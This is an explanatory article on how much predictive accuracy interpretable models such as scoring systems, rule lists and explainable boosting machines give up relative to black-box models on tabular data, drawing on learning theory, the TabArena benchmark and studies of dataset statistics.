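# Which task properties predict a small accuracy cost for interpretable models

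## What is the accuracy cost of interpretability, and how is it measured?

A predictive model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a case (its features) into a guess about an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or what a house will sell for. Machine-learning programs fit these rules to past examples. Some rules are short enough to fit on an index card, while others consist of thousands of decision trees or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow their arithmetic from input to answer. Judges, doctors and officials have good reason to prefer a short rule, because they can check it, challenge it and notice when someone has entered a wrong number. The amount of accuracy they lose by using one varies a great deal from task to task, and researchers disagree about how often they lose any.

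A model is interpretable if a person can read its whole computation, and a black box if it is too large or tangled for that. The accuracy cost of interpretability on a task is the performance of the best black box minus that of the best interpretable model, both measured on test cases that neither model saw during fitting. The cost is negative when the interpretable model performs better.

### The models

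A sparse linear model multiplies a few features by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the weights are small whole numbers, it is called a scoring system. Doctors and criminologists worked out scoring systems by hand long before machine learning. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-line scoring system for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Two or more prior arrests add a point, an age of 18 to 24 adds a point, and an age of 40 or over subtracts one. A person released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, for a predicted risk of 73.1%.

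A rule list is a chain of if-then statements applied in order. Rudin's example has three rules, which predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A decision tree branches instead. A small tree for house prices might first split houses by whether the living area exceeds 200 square metres, then split the large ones by view and the small ones by district, with a price at the end of each path.

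A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature, sometimes with a few terms that combine two features. In a GAM for house prices, the curve for age might fall for forty years and then rise again for historic buildings, and a reader can see this on a graph. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from thousands of tiny decision trees. Each tree uses a single feature, so all the trees for that feature add up to one curve. EBMs are a strong baseline. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and ranked EBMs at the top for predicting numerical outcomes, together with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula.

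Among black-box models, a random forest grows hundreds of deep decision trees on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. To predict a house's price, it might average the estimates of 500 trees. Boosted trees, usually implemented with XGBoost, are built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The first tree might estimate $400,000, the second might add $30,000 to correct the first tree's error, and so on through hundreds of trees. A deep neural network passes its input, which can be a photograph of the house or a table of facts about it, through many layers of weighted sums.

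### The dispute

In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) called for research proposals on explainable AI. The call included a diagram with learning performance on one axis and explainability on the other. It places neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but inaccurate end, with other model families in between. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha write that there seems to be "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, but they describe the diagram, which plots no measurements, as a "notional graph".

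Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She objects that the diagram used to illustrate this trade-off has no units or data behind it, and that it is unclear which algorithms would produce it. Comparing a tree-growing method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, for example, would hardly be a fair test. She claims that on structured data with naturally meaningful features, logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well as boosted trees and neural networks after preprocessing. People who quote her tend to omit the restriction to such data.

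Her evidence varies in strength. The three-rule list above matches the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that draws on more than 130 factors, on data from Broward County, Florida. But COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests the underlying model is readable. The match is therefore weak evidence of how well large, complex models could perform. Her more relevant observation is that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict re-arrest about equally well, for many crime types and many definitions of re-arrest.

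Rudin also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1%. By reading the models, the team then found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and fixing these improved accuracy more than any choice of algorithm had. This is a good argument for working with readable models, though a black box refitted to the corrected data might have improved as well. The example also shows that the two sides are partly measuring different things, since the DARPA diagram compares models on a fixed dataset, while Rudin considers a process in which people read a model, fix the data and start again.

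In a later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues extend the claim to fixed datasets and even to computer vision, where they count some specially designed neural networks as interpretable. They concede that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious, and interpretable models are sometimes less accurate on ordinary data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), for example, the best black box reaches an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

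### Splitting the cost in two

Statistical learning theory offers a way to reason about when a cost should appear. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a constraint. The analyst starts with a large class of models and agrees to choose only from the readable ones within it. The error of any fitted model then has two parts. One is the error of the best model in its class, which no amount of data can remove. The other is estimation error, the extra error that comes from having picked a model on the strength of a finite, noisy sample. Subtracting the black box's error from the interpretable model's gives

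accuracy cost = approximation penalty − saving in estimation error.

The approximation penalty is the part of the accuracy cost that would remain with unlimited data, because the interpretable class cannot express the best function. It is never negative, since the interpretable models are a subset of all the models considered. The saving is the black box's estimation error minus the interpretable model's, and it is usually positive because a smaller class is less able to fit noise.

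Suppose a weighted sum with p coefficients is fitted by least squares to n rows, and the outcome contains random noise with variance σ². The expected squared estimation error is then about pσ²/n, because each coefficient picks up a little of the noise in the sample and contributes about σ²/n. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that under mild conditions this holds when p is much smaller than n, even if the true relationship is not linear. The nonlinear case matters here because the comparison assumes that the interpretable model is wrong.

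*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) proves that the expected excess error is exactly pσ²/(n − p − 1) if the features follow a normal distribution. For a given table of features X, the errors in the coefficients have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the expected excess error on a new case is σ² times the trace of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the features. The average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over random tables is Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), so Σ cancels and leaves a p × p identity matrix, whose trace is p.

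Suppose an interpretable model has 10 coefficients, a larger model has those 10 plus 490 others, and the approximation penalty for using the smaller model is 0.05. With noise variance 1 and n rows of data, the smaller model reduces estimation error by (500 − 10)/n, or 490/n. This saving equals the penalty when n = 490/0.05 = 9,800, so the smaller model predicts better only when there are fewer rows than that. Raising the noise variance to 4 quadruples the saving but doesn't change the penalty, so the break-even point rises to 39,200 rows.

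| Rows | Accuracy cost, noise variance 1 | Accuracy cost, noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.048 | −0.342 |
| 9,800 | 0 | −0.150 |
| 39,200 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0451 | 0.0304 |

The exact formula shifts the first break-even point only to about 10,310 rows. The approximation is much worse when the number of coefficients is close to the number of rows, where the large model performs far worse than pσ²/n implies.

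### Why neural networks do not obey the formula

A formula that counts coefficients gives meaningless results for a modern network. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, has hundreds of millions of weights, and engineers routinely adapt it to a new task with a few thousand labelled examples. Least squares has no unique solution when there are more coefficients than rows.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many free numbers the adaptation needs. They froze the pretrained weights, trained a short list of d numbers, and spread them over all the weights with a fixed random projection. They then found the smallest d that reached 90% of the score from ordinary training. For the large version of RoBERTa, 207 numbers were enough on a paraphrase task with about 3,700 examples, and 774 on a question-matching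 task with 363,000. Larger pretrained models tended to need fewer. The 90% threshold is loose (if ordinary training scores 85%, d only has to reach 76.5%), so these counts cannot simply replace p in the formula, but they are many thousands of times smaller than the raw count.

Pretraining seems to substantially reduce the share of weights a network needs. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar method to a very small pretrained language model and finds that it needs 0.43–0.62% of the 413,314 weights involved, against 14–32% for small networks trained from scratch. This result covers one model on one task, and the paper warns against applying the figure to large models. Larger size can also help without pretraining. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a measure of effective dimension falls as image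 classifiers get wider and deeper.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an explanation that doesn't depend on neural networks. An analyst can combine a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. His example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term, so that fitting uses the high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. On three test problems of varying complexity, this polynomial matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every sample size he tried. Someone judging it only by its number of coefficients would have expected it to do poorly on the small samples.

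This means the black box's estimation error can be much smaller than its size suggests, which reduces the interpretable model's main advantage. If the competing 500-coefficient model in the invented task behaved as though it had 50, the break-even point would drop from 9,800 rows to 800. The effect should be largest where pretraining data are plentiful and labelled rows are few. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) finds in a simplified mathematical model that these are the conditions under which the most compressed representations predict best. Tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, bring the same advantage to spreadsheet data.

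### How a constraint can raise, lower or leave accuracy unchanged

Dziugaite and colleagues describe the possible outcomes for models in general, using the capacity of a class instead of a coefficient count. Capacity is roughly the number of different labellings of the data that the class's members can produce. If the number of rows far exceeds the capacity of the large class, both estimation errors are close to zero and only the approximation penalty remains, so accuracy falls only if that penalty is appreciable. With fewer rows, the interpretability constraint may reduce estimation error substantially. If the reduction exceeds the approximation penalty, accuracy rises because the constraint has reduced overfitting.

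Clean tasks can favour black boxes. Estimation error generally shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, but it can shrink in direct proportion to the number of rows when the best model in the class makes almost no mistakes. If a black box can nearly solve the task and a readable model cannot, the black box's estimation error may shrink faster, which can cancel the benefit of the readable model's smaller class.

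Their analysis also distinguishes the rules that a readable class contains from those an algorithm can find. A rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold, is easy to read. But under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn such a rule from data and write it in that form. Multiplying the rule out gives an equivalent list of three-way "or" conditions that must all hold, which is easy to learn. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 64,000 possible conditions of this kind, and few people would call the result readable. Learning it also takes more data, because the sample size in the learning guarantee grows with the cube of the number of features instead of in proportion to it.

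Failures of search also occur in practice. On a classic test problem, Rudin and colleagues compare a 16-leaf tree from CART, the standard method of 1984, with a 9-leaf tree from a modern algorithm that optimises accuracy and size together. The CART tree scores 69.44% on test cases and the smaller tree scores 73.15%. A study that used only CART would have counted those 3.7 points as accuracy lost to interpretability.

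The theory assumes that the analyst fixes the set of interpretable models without looking at the training data. It therefore doesn't cover the process Rudin cares about most, in which people read a first model and use what they learn to rebuild the features.

### Four choices that change the measured cost

The accuracy cost reported in a study depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) is an unusually clear example because it reports seven metrics for seven models on two public-policy tasks. One task uses 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can decide which quarter of the houses to inspect. Four of the metrics are enough to show the problem.

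| Metric (housing) | XGBoost | Random forest | Best interpretable model | Cost against XGBoost | Cost against random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Precision in the top 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Recall in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Changing only the reference model moves the accuracy cost, measured in precision, from 0.07 to zero. Against XGBoost, changing the metric moves the cost from 0.07 to slightly below zero. Plain accuracy is not very informative on this task, since a dummy model that ignores the features scores 0.75. The precision figures also need some care because they rank the models differently from recall. If every model picked the same number of houses, the two rankings would match, because both metrics would count the same correct picks.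 Yet the decision tree has the best precision of the interpretable models and the worst recall. This may be because Bell and colleagues define precision over the predicted positives within the top quarter. The recall gap of 0.03 is probably the better guide to what an assessor would notice.

Even with the metric fixed, an accuracy gap can look large or small depending on how it is expressed. The GAM's AUC of 0.900 is less than two points below the black box's 0.917. But the GAM puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.3% for the black box, which is about a fifth more mistakes.

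The analyst chooses how small the interpretable model must be, and Rudin shows one way to make that choice explicit. Her fitting procedure minimises the training error plus a constant λ times the number of terms in the model. At λ = 0.01, the analyst accepts one more percentage point of training error for each term removed. Size can also mean the number of data rows used for a prediction. The method in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) predicts each case by a weighted vote of labelled rows, so a person checks a prediction by looking at the rows that carried weight. When tuned purely for accuracy, the method spreads its weight over the equivalent of 11–29% of the rows, which can be far too many to inspect. Users can force it to rely on fewer rows, but this lowers accuracy, and the paper measures the trade-off on 55 datasets.

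The same experiments show how much accuracy depends on features. At comparable sparsity, a vote among the nearest rows is about five percentage points more accurate when a pretrained network measures similarity than when the method compares the raw columns. *XNNTab* (2025) goes further by using a neural network to learn new features, which people describe and a linear model uses to make the prediction. It beats standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It ties with XGBoost on two of them and does slightly worse on another. The network that computes the features is as opaque as any other, so how interpretable the model remains depends on whether the descriptions capture what the features respond to.

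Researchers can also remove features for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Zip codes were the most important predictors in Bell and colleagues' first housing models, but the team removed them, partly because study participants could not be expected to know the areas and partly because zip codes correlate with race. The accuracy costs in the table were measured without zip codes.

### Do people understand interpretable models better?

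Bell and colleagues tested whether people understand interpretable models better, which might justify any loss of accuracy. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for a task on predicting school failure, and 168 who worked in real estate for the housing task. Each participant saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest). The black box came either alone or with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a given prediction. All participants also saw a summary of which features mattered most overall. They then predicted the model's output for a new case, named its most important feature, and rated how well they understood the model.

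In both fields, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on the two objective tasks, but participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. The tree diagram misled many people into thinking the feature at the top was the most important, although the instructions indicated otherwise. For the housing tree, 30 of 76 people named living area as the most important feature, 24 named the size of the house above ground, and 20 named the house's grade. With the linear regression, 71 of 84 named grade.

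These results are weak evidence of equal understanding. With one question per task and model, a failure to find a difference is compatible with a moderate difference in either direction. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question about the most important feature confused some participants, who answered for the single case in front of them. No real pupil or tax bill was at stake. Anticipating an output is also a different skill from finding a flaw in the computation, which an auditor can do with a readable model but not with a summary of feature importance. The study does undermine the assumption that whoever has to use a readable model will understand it without help. Accepting the accuracy cost provides a computation that somebody can check, but the people who work with it may still need training to do so.

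## How large is the cost on tabular data?

Very simple models can do well on tabular data, which come in rows and columns, like a bank's loan records or a hospital's admissions. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use a single feature. On most of sixteen standard datasets, the best such rule came within a few percentage points of the decision trees of the time. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, compared linear discriminant analysis, a weighted sum that dates from the 1930s, with the best published results. It typically achieved about nine-tenths of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. Hand argued that the remaining gains were often too small to matter in practice, where populations and definitions change.

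A model can achieve nine-tenths of the best model's improvement over guessing the most common class and still make noticeably more mistakes than the best model. Suppose guessing is wrong 40% of the time and the best model is wrong 10% of the time. The other model is then wrong 13% of the time, so it makes 30% more mistakes.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned every model with an extensive cross-validated search over its settings, which took 68,500 model runs in all. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. This conclusion still allows for accuracy losses on some datasets, and twenty datasets are too few to show how common large losses are.

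### How TabArena compares models

TabArena is a larger benchmark, and its maintainers keep adding new models to it. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (*TabArena*, 2025) built it from 51 of the 1,053 datasets they screened from earlier studies. They dropped duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images or text, and tables whose rows cannot be split at random because, for example, their order in time matters. The remaining datasets have 748 to 150,000 rows. In 38 the task is to predict a category (classification), and in 13 it is to predict a number (regression).

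TabArena runs most models with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives. The "tuned" version of a model uses the settings that did best in cross-validation on the training rows. The "tuned and ensembled" version averages the predictions from several settings. No new features are engineered, so TabArena measures the loss of accuracy on fixed datasets, not over the whole process that Rudin considers.

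The benchmark's error measure depends on the task. For two classes it is 1 − AUC, the share of pairs, with one case from each class, that the model ranks in the wrong order. For more than two classes it is log-loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the true class. For regression it is root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is roughly the size of a typical error, with large errors weighted more heavily.

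TabArena summarises these errors in two main ways. One is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. On each dataset, every pair of models plays a match that the model with the lower error wins, and the ratings are the numbers that best account for the results. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. The scale sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

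The other summary is improvability, which measures how much lower the best model's error is on the same dataset:

improvability = 100% × (model's error − lowest error) / model's error.

TabArena averages improvability over the datasets. The denominator is the model's own error, so an improvability of 50% means the model has twice the error of the best one. Even the top-rated model scores above zero because it is not the best on every dataset.

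Improvability can make a small AUC gap look large. On jm1, a software defect dataset, Erickson and colleagues report an AUC of 0.736 for the EBM and 0.776 for the best model. The gap of 0.040 gives an improvability of 15%. On a Polish company bankruptcy dataset, the gap is only 0.017 (0.964 against 0.981), but the improvability is 47% because the EBM's error is already small.

### The standings in October 2026

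*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the full 99-entry leaderboard as of October 2026. The table below shows four of the entries. Kumo-Tabular, the top-rated entry, is a tabular foundation model run with its default settings. The other three are tuned and ensembled. CatBoost is a popular implementation of boosted trees, and the EBM and the linear models are interpretable.

| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Improvability | Elo, classification | Improvability | Elo, regression | Improvability |
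|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% | 1,920 | 5.7% | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 16.7% | 1,400 | 19.0% | 1,521 | 10.2% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,302 | 22.1% | 1,150 | 16.4% |
| Linear | 988 | 33.8% | 1,070 | 32.1% | 435 | 38.7% |

The overall ratings imply that the EBM loses to CatBoost about 70% of the time and to Kumo-Tabular about 98% of the time. The EBM beats the linear models about 82% of the time, so the choice of interpretable model matters a lot.

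A win rate doesn't measure how large each win is. On a dataset about people falling behind on loans, CatBoost has an AUC of 0.867 and the EBM 0.865. On a dataset about whether drivers accept a coupon, CatBoost has 0.844 and the EBM 0.807. Each result counts as one win for CatBoost. A model that was better by only 0.001 on every dataset would win every match and could have a very large lead in Elo.

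If each model's improvability were the same on every dataset, the EBM's error would be about 5% higher than CatBoost's (0.833/0.794 = 1.05) and about 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's (0.956/0.794 = 1.20). But improvability varies widely between datasets, so these figures are only rough estimates.

The EBM does much worse on regression than on classification. CatBoost's expected win rate against the EBM is 64% on the classification tasks and 89% on the regression tasks, and Kumo-Tabular's rises from 97% to more than 99%. On regression, the EBM ranks slightly below a tuned and ensembled random forest, which has a rating of 1,183. The regression ratings are imprecise because there are only 13 datasets, and the EBM's error bar extends 190 points below its rating.

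The EBM entry is an ensemble over settings, which also makes it somewhat harder to interpret than a single EBM. For regression, an average of additive models is itself additive, so a reader could still plot one curve per feature, but for classification the ensemble averages probabilities and no longer splits exactly into such curves. Without this ensembling, the tuned EBM performs only slightly worse, with a rating of 1,220 and an improvability of 21.2%.

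### The cost in ordinary units

Erickson and colleagues also publish each model's score on each dataset. These scores date from 2025, before the current leaders appeared, but they show how much less accurate the EBM is than boosted trees and the best black box of that year. The table shows scores for the tuned and ensembled versions of the EBM and CatBoost, and the best score any other single model reached in any version. Higher is better for AUC and lower is better for RMSE.

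| Task | Metric | EBM | CatBoost | Best black box in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | AUC | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Defects in software | AUC | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.776 |
| Acceptance of a coupon by drivers | AUC | 0.807 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Medical insurance expenses | RMSE | 4,499 | 4,519 | 4,508 |
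| Price of a diamond | RMSE | 612 | 521 | 510 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | RMSE | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

On two-class tasks, the EBM usually scores almost as well as CatBoost. Across 28 of the 30 such datasets (excluding one on equipment failures and one on employees' access rights), the median difference in AUC is 0.001. CatBoost scores higher on 15, the EBM scores higher on 12, and they tie on one. Only three of CatBoost's leads exceed 0.01, and the largest by far is 0.037, on the coupon dataset.

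On regression tasks, by contrast, CatBoost has the lower error on 12 of the 13 datasets, and the EBM's RMSE is 9% higher at the median. The EBM is slightly better on insurance expenses, but 18% worse on diamonds and 45% worse on aerofoil noise. Results also vary across the eight tasks with more than two classes. The EBM has a slightly lower log-loss than CatBoost on a dataset about complications after heart attacks. But on one about phishing websites, its log-loss is 0.357, almost the same as logistic regression's and about 50% higher than CatBoost's 0.239.

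The EBM's median cost against the best black box of 2025 is between 0.008 and 0.009 on the 28 two-class datasets. This somewhat overstates what an analyst would lose, because the best black box on each dataset is picked from dozens of candidates after the test scores are known, and some of those winners were lucky. On the smaller datasets, AUC varies by 0.02 or 0.03 from one test split to another. Improvability has the same bias, since it also compares each model with a winner chosen in hindsight. The comparison with CatBoost avoids this bias because CatBoost was chosen in advance.

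### How tabular foundation models predict

A boosted-tree model builds its trees from scratch using the labelled rows of each new table. A tabular foundation model has already learned how to use labelled rows to make predictions by training on a very large number of other tables, and its weights stay fixed on a new one. The network takes the labelled rows and the rows to predict together and outputs the predictions in a single pass.

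Cheng and colleagues trained their model, TabAbax, entirely on artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects and makes each variable a random function of its causes. It then generates rows, keeps some of the variables as columns and chooses one as the outcome. The program discards tables whose columns cannot predict the outcome. During training, the model receives the outcomes for some rows and predicts the rest, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The published schedule has 550,000 steps with 64 tables each, or about 35 million tables.

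Prediction on a real table then goes through four stages:

1. The network turns each cell into a list of numbers, and for the labelled rows it adds information about the outcome.
2. It updates each cell's numbers using other cells in the same column and then other cells in the same row, and does both a second time. This is where it can pick up interactions between features.
3. It compresses each row into a single list of numbers.
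4. It compares each unlabelled row with the labelled ones and combines their information, with more weight on the rows that are most relevant. For a classification task it outputs a probability for each class. For a regression task it outputs 999 points of the predicted distribution and averages them.

Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that the final step in different models of this type is something like a simple vote among similar rows. A person may be able to inspect that vote, as with the kernel-regression method described earlier, but a large network still determines which rows count as similar. In TabAbax, this network has about 29 million weights. An auditor also has no fitted rule for the particular task to examine, because each prediction depends on the whole table of labelled rows.

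These foundation models have also made strong predictions quicker to obtain. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model takes a median of about two seconds to fit per 1,000 training rows, compared with more than 1,300 seconds for tuning CatBoost. The comparison is imperfect because the foundation model runs on a powerful graphics processor, but analysts no longer have to search through hundreds of settings to get a very accurate black-box model.

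Cheng and colleagues warn that discarding unpredictable tables from a model's artificial training data could leave the model less prepared for real data with weak signals and a lot of noise.

### The reference has moved

The highest-rated single model in the 2025 standings was RealMLP, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. Its expected win rate against the EBM was 83%, compared with 98% for Kumo-Tabular in October 2026. Over the same period, the EBM's improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6% and CatBoost's from 7.6% to 16.7%. The benchmark still uses 51 datasets, so most of the rise probably reflects stronger competitors. According to Prior Labs, every method in the top ten in September 2026 was either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

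On a dataset of Polish bankruptcies, the measured cost depends heavily on which black box the EBM is compared with. In 2025 the EBM's AUC of 0.964 was better than CatBoost's 0.960, so a study that used boosted trees as its black box would have found a negative accuracy cost. Prior Labs now describes the dataset as almost perfectly solved, with an AUC above 0.997, so the EBM's cost is at least 0.033. The EBM puts 3.6% of pairs of bankrupt and non-bankrupt companies in the wrong order, while the leading models get fewer than 0.3% wrong. On a dataset for detecting contaminants in hazelnut spread, the EBM also beat CatBoost, by 0.976 to 0.974, and the leading models have since passed 0.997.

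If the EBM's scores have not changed since 2025, its improvability is now at least 91% on the bankruptcies and 87% on the hazelnut spread. These two datasets, out of 51, contribute about 3.5 of the 20.6 percentage points in its average improvability. Prior Labs reports that the same two datasets account for most of its own model's remaining improvability gap to a rival. The typical loss is therefore smaller than the average suggests, even against the new leaders.

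Still, boosted trees now share most of the EBM's gap to the top model. The EBM trails Kumo-Tabular by 16.2 percentage points of improvability but trails CatBoost by only 3.9. CatBoost would lose to Kumo-Tabular about 96% of the time.

This limits what older studies can show about the accuracy cost today. Before 2025, researchers usually measured that cost against random forests, boosted trees or neural networks trained on one dataset at a time. Rudin's claim about structured data and the 90-dataset study by Goethals and colleagues both concern such models. Their results are still good evidence about the cost relative to those models, and the 2025 scores support the view that it is often negligible for two-class tasks. But the older results cannot show that an interpretable model matches the best black box available today. The foundation models' lead over boosted trees also depends on the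 kind of table. It is smaller on BeyondArena, a benchmark that adds larger tables and tables split by time or group.

A bank that would otherwise use CatBoost still loses about as much accuracy by switching to an EBM as it would have in 2025. A bank willing to use a foundation model gives up more by choosing an EBM instead, but the difference is hard to express in ordinary units because the leaderboards report ratings and averages. That bank would need to run both models on its own data before choosing between them.

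## Can measurable properties of a dataset predict the cost?

If an analyst could tell from a dataset that an interpretable model would do well on it, they would not need to build a black box for comparison. Researchers have looked for predictors among dataset statistics, which are computed before modelling and include the number of rows, the skewness of the columns and how well a straight line separates the classes. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022), in *The Non-Linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility*, measured the accuracy cost on 90 datasets and tested which statistics were associated with it.

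### How the cost varies across 90 datasets

Goethals and colleagues used every two-class dataset in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks (PMLB), a public collection of real and simulated tables. Their interpretable models were decision trees, logistic regressions and sets of if-then rules. They capped each at seven elements (nodes, coefficients or rules) because psychologists often put the limit of short-term memory at about seven items. Their black boxes were random forests, neural networks and support vector machines with curved boundaries between the classes. They also counted trees, regressions and rule sets with more than 50 elements as black boxes. They trained each model on 75% of the rows and compared the best interpretable model with the best black box on the rest, mainly by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

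The best black box beat the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The accuracy gap was small on most datasets, but the black box did far better on a few, and the interpretable model did far better on a few others. A useful prediction therefore has to identify the few datasets where the interpretable model loses much accuracy, since guessing that the loss is small is right most of the time anyway.

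INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article for managers about the same study, seems to contradict this. It reports that an interpretable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets. Both figures can be right only if the article counts small losses as no loss, and it doesn't give a threshold for what counts as small.

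*Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black-Box Counterparts?* (2024) looks more closely at datasets with a large cost. It compares several black boxes with a sparse weighted sum that can include interactions but needs stronger evidence to add one than to add a single feature. On 110 PMLB datasets, the weighted sum came within 5% of the best model on 62% of the tasks with numerical outcomes and, going by the results table, 79% of those with two classes. The paper then examines four datasets where a random forest did much better:

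- Two datasets concern sleep apnoea. On one of them, the weighted sum explained 38% of the variance in the test outcomes and the random forest explained 96%. The software's default settings had thrown out every candidate interaction. With that filter relaxed, the weighted sum's cross-validated figure rose from 25% to 91%.
- One dataset, on boxing, has 120 rows and two features. The researchers suspected a curved relationship, which the default settings could not fit.
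- One dataset, parity5+5, has ten yes-or-no features. The outcome depends only on whether the number of ones among five of them is even. The random forest had an AUC of 0.971 and the weighted sum had 0.500, which is no better than chance.

At least two of the four large gaps therefore came from a software setting rather than from a limit on what a readable model can express, and no statistic computed from the data could have predicted that.

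### The statistics that go with a high cost

Goethals and colleagues used a regression to predict the accuracy cost from the dataset statistics and found five significant predictors. A positive coefficient means that the cost tends to increase with the statistic.

| Statistic | What it measures | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1v | Overlap between the classes along the straight direction that separates them best | 0.15 | 0.003 |
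| L1 | How far misclassified cases lie from a fitted linear boundary | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| N3 | Share of rows whose nearest neighbour belongs to the other class | −0.23 | 0.002 |
| NsRatio | Irrelevant information in the features, relative to relevant information | −0.72 | 0.0000000005 |
| EqNumAttr | Number of average features needed to account for the outcome | −0.72 | 0.0000000005 |

F1v and L1 both measure how badly a straight boundary separates the classes. Their positive signs make sense, since a small model does worst when the boundary is complicated.

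NsRatio is a noise ratio based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between a feature and the outcome is the number of bits by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The ratio is then

noise ratio = (total entropy of the features − total mutual information) / total mutual information.

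Suppose a table has ten features with one bit of entropy each. If each feature carries 0.5 bits of information about the outcome, the noise ratio is (10 − 5)/5 = 1. If each carries 0.1 bits, it is (10 − 1)/1 = 9. The negative coefficient means that interpretable models tend to lose less accuracy relative to black boxes on the second kind of table. Goethals and colleagues found that both kinds of model performed worse when the noise ratio was high, but the difference was larger for black boxes. They suggest that black boxes may fit more of the noise or use more of the irrelevant features.

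The rows for NsRatio and EqNumAttr are identical, so they count as one finding. Both statistics divide by the average information that a feature carries about the outcome, so both become very large when that average is close to zero.

The noise ratio can be a seriously misleading measure of noise because it is calculated from one feature at a time. In parity5+5, no single feature predicts the outcome, so the ratio is extremely high. Yet the data contain no noise, because five features together determine the outcome exactly. In the regression, a high ratio predicts a low cost, but the actual cost here is close to the maximum. N3 is similarly ambiguous. Nearest neighbours can belong to different classes either because the labels are random or because the boundary between the classes is intricate.

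### How far to trust the regression

Goethals and colleagues considered 70 statistics, with only 90 datasets to test them on. If none of the 70 were related to the cost, separate tests at the 5% level would still produce three or four significant results on average. A strict correction divides 0.05 by 70, which requires a p-value below about 0.0007. Only the noise ratio and its duplicate meet that threshold in the table above.

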